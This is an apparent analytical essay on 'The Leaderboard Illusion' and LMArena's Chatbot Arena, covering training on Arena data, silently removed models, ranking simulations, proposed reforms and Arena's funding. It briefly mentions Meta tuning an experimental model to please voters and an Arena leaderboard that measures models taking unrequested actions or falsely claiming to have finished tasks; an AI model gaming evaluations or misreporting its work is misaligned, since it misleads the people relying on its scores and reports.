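The authors interpret the results as a sign of overfitting, which means doing well on familiar material and worse elsewhere. Their main evidence is that the large gain on ArenaHard did not carry over to MMLU. But MMLU scores hardly fell. The copy with the most Arena data lost 0.6 points, less than the copy with 30%, so scores did not decline steadily as Arena data increased. The authors describe "a clear divergence" in the main text, but in the appendix they call the three scores very similar.

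MMLU is also a poor test of overfitting to the Arena. It mostly measures knowledge that a model picks up before fine-tuning, and training on any kind of conversation might leave that knowledge unchanged. A better test would use open-ended questions from people who do not use the Arena, with human judges. If the gain disappeared there, the model would have adapted to the Arena alone; otherwise, it would have become a better chatbot. In their conference slides, Singh and colleagues refer to an "overfitting risk", which describes their evidence better.

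LMArena sees no problem with the gain itself, writing that when data helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing!" This is reasonable if the Arena's users want what other people want. "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives reasons to doubt that they do. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out long documents, and its users are disproportionately software developers. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concern *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. A Meta speaker quoted by Willison similarly complained that such tests are often skewed towards things ordinary people don't use Meta's products for.

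Training on Arena data changes the ranking only if some companies gain more from it than others. The experiment compares having Arena data with having none, and the quantities were modest. The 30% copy trained on about 50,000 Arena examples and the 70% copy on about 116,000. The organisers had already published 106,000 conversations from the summer of 2024 and the earlier 33,000, so a laboratory without an API could have assembled a training set of either size.

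"The Leaderboard Illusion" calls its estimate of the gains from training on Arena data conservative, because closed-model companies may have five to ten times as much data as the experiment used. The extra data could add to their advantage, but returns may diminish. Measured in points, the first 50,000 Arena examples closed 154 points of the gap and the next 66,000 closed about 50. Recent data may be worth more than a larger amount of old data, since the mix of questions changes, but the experiment did not compare old prompts with new ones.

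### Whether companies train this way

*The Leaderboard Illusion* says companies probably use their Arena data to gain an advantage, because so much depends on the ranking. It notes that they could do this without training on the prompts directly, by using them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in their training data, or to generate similar questions. Arena's organisers also expect companies to use the data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered early access to providers "who wish to improve their models", and Arena still shares conversations from tests of unreleased models for that purpose.

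The closest known case is the experimental Maverick, which Meta tuned to please voters. In their statement about it, reproduced in Willison (2025), the organisers did not say what data Meta used.

Later research has mostly examined incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies companies that target a benchmark in their final stages of training. It treats this as a game in which the benchmark's designer sets the rules and the companies then compete. Each company has a model of unknown quality and can raise its score by spending resources on improvements that help only on the benchmark.

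*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines whether rankings based on users' preferences lead companies to invest in the same abilities. It cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that an ordinary win rate can make models more alike, while some weighted win rates reward specialisation. These studies explain why a company would want to tune its models for the Arena, but they are theoretical and do not test what any company did with its Arena data. No public evidence shows that any provider raised its rank by training on the prompts it collected there.

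## Silent removal of models, the proposed reforms and the Arena's rules since

A model collects votes and users' questions only while the Arena keeps showing it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* alleges that the organisers cut most older models' battles to almost none without announcing it. It also alleges that the removals affected open models most and made the ranking less reliable.

### Counting the removals

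"The Leaderboard Illusion" concluded that the organisers had silently removed 205 models. It based this count on public leaderboard files for 3 March to 23 April 2025, in which 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer. The organisers' list of retired models, in the site's public code, had only 47 names.

That figure is too high, because it includes models on the official list. The authors also give percentages for each licence group, and these are enough to work out the numbers behind them:

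| Licence group | Public models | Inactive | Inactive and on the official list | Silently removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 120 | 96 (80%) | 36 (30%) | 60 (50%) |
| Open-weight | 82 | 73 (89%) | 2 (2.4%) | 71 (86.6%) |
| Open-source | 41 | 36 (87.8%) | 0 | 36 (87.8%) |
| All | 243 | 205 | 38 | 167 |

So 205 is the number of all inactive models, and about 167 of them disappeared silently. "The Leaderboard Illusion" supports this reading by reporting that 64% of the silently removed models were open, which matches 107 out of 167. Open models make up only 53% of the 205. The calculation also suggests that the main text swaps the rates for open-weight and open-source models, giving the open-weight rate of 89% to open-source models. Nine of the 47 names on the official list remain unexplained, but subtracting all 47 from 205 still leaves 158 silent removals.

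"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not specify whether its threshold for silent removal, "an average of 10 or fewer battles", means per day, per leaderboard update or something else. Three million votes in two years come to roughly 4,100 a day. With two models in each battle, an equal split among 243 models would give each about 34 battles a day. If the threshold means per day, a model with ten battles would get less than a third of that share but would still be on the site. The period also overlaps with Meta's burst of private testing in March, and the paper points out that extra battles for private variants leave fewer for public models. Some of the 205 models may therefore have had fewer battles for a few weeks without anyone deciding to retire them.

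"The Leaderboard Illusion" bases its claim that models were removed silently on their absence from the public list. That absence cannot show what the organisers told other companies in private, but Arena did not dispute the claim in its 2025 reply and promised to mark retired models explicitly.

### Whether open models fared worse

Open models were 51% of the public models and 53% of the inactive ones, so they were removed only slightly more than their numbers would predict. The gap is wider among the models that remained, with one closed model in five still active compared with one open model in nine. If licences had played no part, chance would produce a gap this large a little less than one time in ten. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also does not adjust for age or strength, although the site deliberately shows new models and the top ten more often. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta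 and DeepSeek had between three and ten active models each, so these six companies made at least 25 of the 38 active models.

The groups differ far more in how often the organisers announced the removal. They listed 36 of the 96 inactive closed models but only two of the 109 inactive open ones. This may be because a closed model often leaves the site when its maker switches off the API, which is a definite event to record. An open model stays downloadable, and it leaves the site when nobody wants to pay to run it or when the organisers decide it has been there long enough.

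Under their written policy of December 2024, the organisers could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two more recent models "and/or" if more than three providers offered something strictly better at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues reasonably object that outsiders could not check such a rule. The organisers could retire any model with two successors, however good it is, if "or" applies, but could never retire a small laboratory's only model if "and" applies. The policy also did not define a series, and prices vary from one host to another. The paper adds that some of the removed models did not meet the criteria, but does not say how many.

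"The Leaderboard Illusion" accepts that removing some models is unavoidable. If 243 models shared the votes equally, a new model would need about three months to collect 3,000, whereas with 38 models it needs two weeks.

### A model that leaves halfway

To show that removals can distort a ranking, "The Leaderboard Illusion" simulates four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. Model B beats D in 90% of battles on Task 1 but only 20% on Task 2, and C's win rate against D drops from 70% to 10%. The first 1,000 battles come mostly from Task 1, and the next 1,000 shift towards Task 2. When D is removed halfway, the method ranks A and D lower, and B and C higher, than in a run where all four stay to the end.

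This happens because D is removed when only its bad results have been recorded. B and C never face D on Task 2, where it would usually beat them, and A misses out on easy wins, since it beats D 80% of the time on that task.

Readers can check this by hand using the win rates in the paper's appendix. Assuming each half uses only one task, every available pair is compared equally often and a tie counts as half a win, the order is A, B, D, C if all four models stay and B, A, C, D if D is removed, so all four models change rank.

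"The Leaderboard Illusion" treats the run without removals as the true ranking, but that run puts B above D because it pools old votes with new ones. On Task 2 alone, which is mostly what users are asking by the end, the order would be A, D, B, C. The changing mix of tasks therefore causes part of the distortion, and keeping every model on the site would not fix that part. Giving recent votes more weight would help, as would separate leaderboards for different tasks.

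The simulated changes are also very large. On the Arena's scale, B goes from leading D by about 380 points to trailing by about 240. The real mix of questions has changed, but nothing in the data suggests swings that large. Singh and colleagues found that languages other than English rose from 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024, while Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024 and then fell to 6.2%. If a retired model were 100 points stronger, relative to its rivals, in other languages than in English, a shift of 20 percentage points towards those languages would have raised its score by at most about 20 points had it stayed. Missing that gain could leave it several places lower on a crowded leaderboard, but would not overturn the rankings as a whole. The Arena also has separate leaderboards for the main languages, which this shift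 does not affect.

### Too few links between models

The other simulation tests how Bradley-Terry rankings depend on which models battle each other. The authors gave seven models true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and ran 2,000 battles without ties. When any two models could meet, the method recovered the true order. When only certain pairs could meet, the method put the four models rated 1200 or below in the wrong order, although the number of battles was the same.

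This confirms a known property of the method, but the authors do not show that the Arena's network has such gaps. They write only that it "can potentially become disconnected", though they could have tested this for most of the site's history with their 1.8 million battle records. A break also seems unlikely, because retiring a model does not delete its old battles, and newcomers face established models that once faced the retired ones. The network would split only if the site replaced nearly all its models at once.

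A slower loss of precision is more plausible, because each link in a chain of shared opponents adds error. If the links are equally uncertain and independent, a comparison across four links has twice the error of a comparison across one. This mostly affects comparisons between a current model and one retired long ago, which few buyers need.

Both simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking. Because they don't use real votes, they cannot establish whether the Arena's ranking was wrong in 2025 or by how many places.

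### The five reforms

The authors sent the organisers five recommendations before publishing and called them "urgent and necessary for restoring scientific integrity". The table compares each recommendation with the organisers' 2025 response and with the rules in the late October 2026 version of Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Reform | Organisers' answer in 2025 | Rule in October 2026 | Result |
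|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested score, with no retraction | Declined, but promised a "provisional" label in some cases | Arena gives test results privately to the provider and labels a pre-tested model's score "preliminary" | Refused, with a label added |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at once | Promised to state that every provider may test several | Providers may test several, within the system's capacity | Refused |
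| Retire models evenly across licence groups | Promised only to explain retirement more clearly | Arena gives example reasons for retirement and no quotas | Refused |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Defended showing the best models more often | Sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments | Partly adopted |
| List every removed model | Agreed to mark retired models | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles | Adopted |

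"The Leaderboard Illusion" called above all for Arena to publish every score, but Arena's rules still let a company withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete, and nobody else sees the result. Arena states openly in its *FAQ* that companies test many variations to find the best one, and that a score reaches the public leaderboard if the model passes "the company's criteria for public release" and Arena's own requirements. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it will not stop the test and it publishes the score, so a company can no longer hide a bad result for a model it has already released.

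The label on scores now covers more models than the organisers first proposed. In their 2025 reply, they planned to mark a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel, so a company testing exactly ten would have avoided the label. They would have lifted it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but it requires "enough" votes instead of 2,000. It is also unclear from the rule whether the old votes still count towards the score. If they do, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones would only halve the part of the score that came from lucky selection. Dropping the old votes would remove that part at once, and Arena could do so without revealing any company's secrets. The label also omits the number of variants the company tried, which Willison had asked for.

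*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes two different caps on the variants a provider can test. Its summary suggests at most three per provider at a time, while the fuller discussion asks for a limit on each model launch. Under the first, a company with enough time could still test 27 variants in nine batches. A limit of three per launch would reduce the benefit of luck much more. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 13 points too high by chance, compared with about five for the best of three. The authors want the limit to apply to a whole company, since outsiders cannot check which variants belong to which product. That would be hard on a company with several product lines, such as Google, and generous to one with a single model. Arena has not set a limit of either kind.

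### Retirement, sampling and data

To even out removals, "The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group once the rankings have settled. Applied once to the 243 models of 2025, this would have removed about 73 and left 170, more than four times the 38 then active. With 170 models, a new one would have waited about two months for 3,000 votes. Getting down to 38 would have taken five or six cuts, and the paper does not specify how often the organisers should make them. Cutting within each group would also keep some open models, possibly including Cohere's Aya, while removing stronger closed ones.

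The request for clear retirement criteria in "The Leaderboard Illusion" deserved a better response. Arena's current policy still mentions a newer model "in the same series" and cheaper, strictly better alternatives, but only as examples of why it might retire a model. It no longer requires at least 3,000 votes, two newer models in the series, or more than three better alternatives. Outsiders now have even fewer criteria for checking a decision than they did in 2024.

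LMArena promised to record retired models in a public list from 15 June 2025, and its current policy covers every model retired from battles. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had called for the list to include models that the site no longer samples regularly. A model left in the pool with almost no battles would not have to be listed, and according to the paper, most of the 2025 removals happened this way.

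Arena's wording on sampling has changed again within the past year. In April 2026, Arena gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of its adjustments to uniform sampling. The October version drops the example and mentions only leaderboard integrity and the user experience. Arena may have stopped favouring those models or only stopped saying so. Uniform sampling would answer the complaint that some public models got ten times as many battles as others, but it isn't the uncertainty-based rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed and "The Leaderboard Illusion" asked Arena to restore.

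Arena sets no such standard for private variants. It requires at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone. The other 80% may each include an unreleased model, so private variants could supply up to 40% of all answers and receive up to 80% of the questions. These are upper limits, not measured rates, but they are high enough to allow the unequal access to data that the paper describes.

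Arena has also changed what it promises to share. In mid-2025, LMArena said it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. In its 2026 policy, Arena commits to releasing "a fraction of the data", though it still says anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases. A fraction may be enough to check the method, but it is not enough to check each published score. The old policy also limited companies to a sample of up to 20% of the votes from a private test, while the new one gives no limit.

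One of the newer rules goes further than "The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed. A company may put a model on the leaderboard at launch, before its general release, only if it confirms in writing that the public will get the same model within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested the model again. The company must also keep the model available for 30 days. This rule closes the gap that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick exposed, and it is the clearest improvement since 2025. But it does not limit how many other models a company can try before choosing which one to release.

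### Arena as a business

Arena now earns some of its money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses feedback from the site's users to analyse how models perform. Arena lists "enterprises, model labs, and developers" as customers and says the service helps them improve future products.

LMArena's business has grown fast. In January 2026, the company announced in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* that it had raised $150 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. The round valued it at $1.7 billion (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). Annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was then $30 million. By June it had reached $100 million, all of it from paid evaluations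 according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. On 8 October the company announced another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

Arena introduced a new leaderboard for alignment alongside its October funding. It scores models on whether they take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary results. Arena's announcement, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), said that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and that Arena is taking on this role.

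That claim is harder to make for a company that sells to the laboratories on its leaderboard. Nobody has shown that a paying customer received a better rank, and Arena would lose much of its value if anyone did. The pressure on its rules is easier to see, because private results, unlimited variants and shared conversations all help a laboratory prepare a launch. The reforms Arena refused would have taken away the first two. Arena does not mention the paid service on its policy page or explain there how it keeps that work separate from the public ranking.
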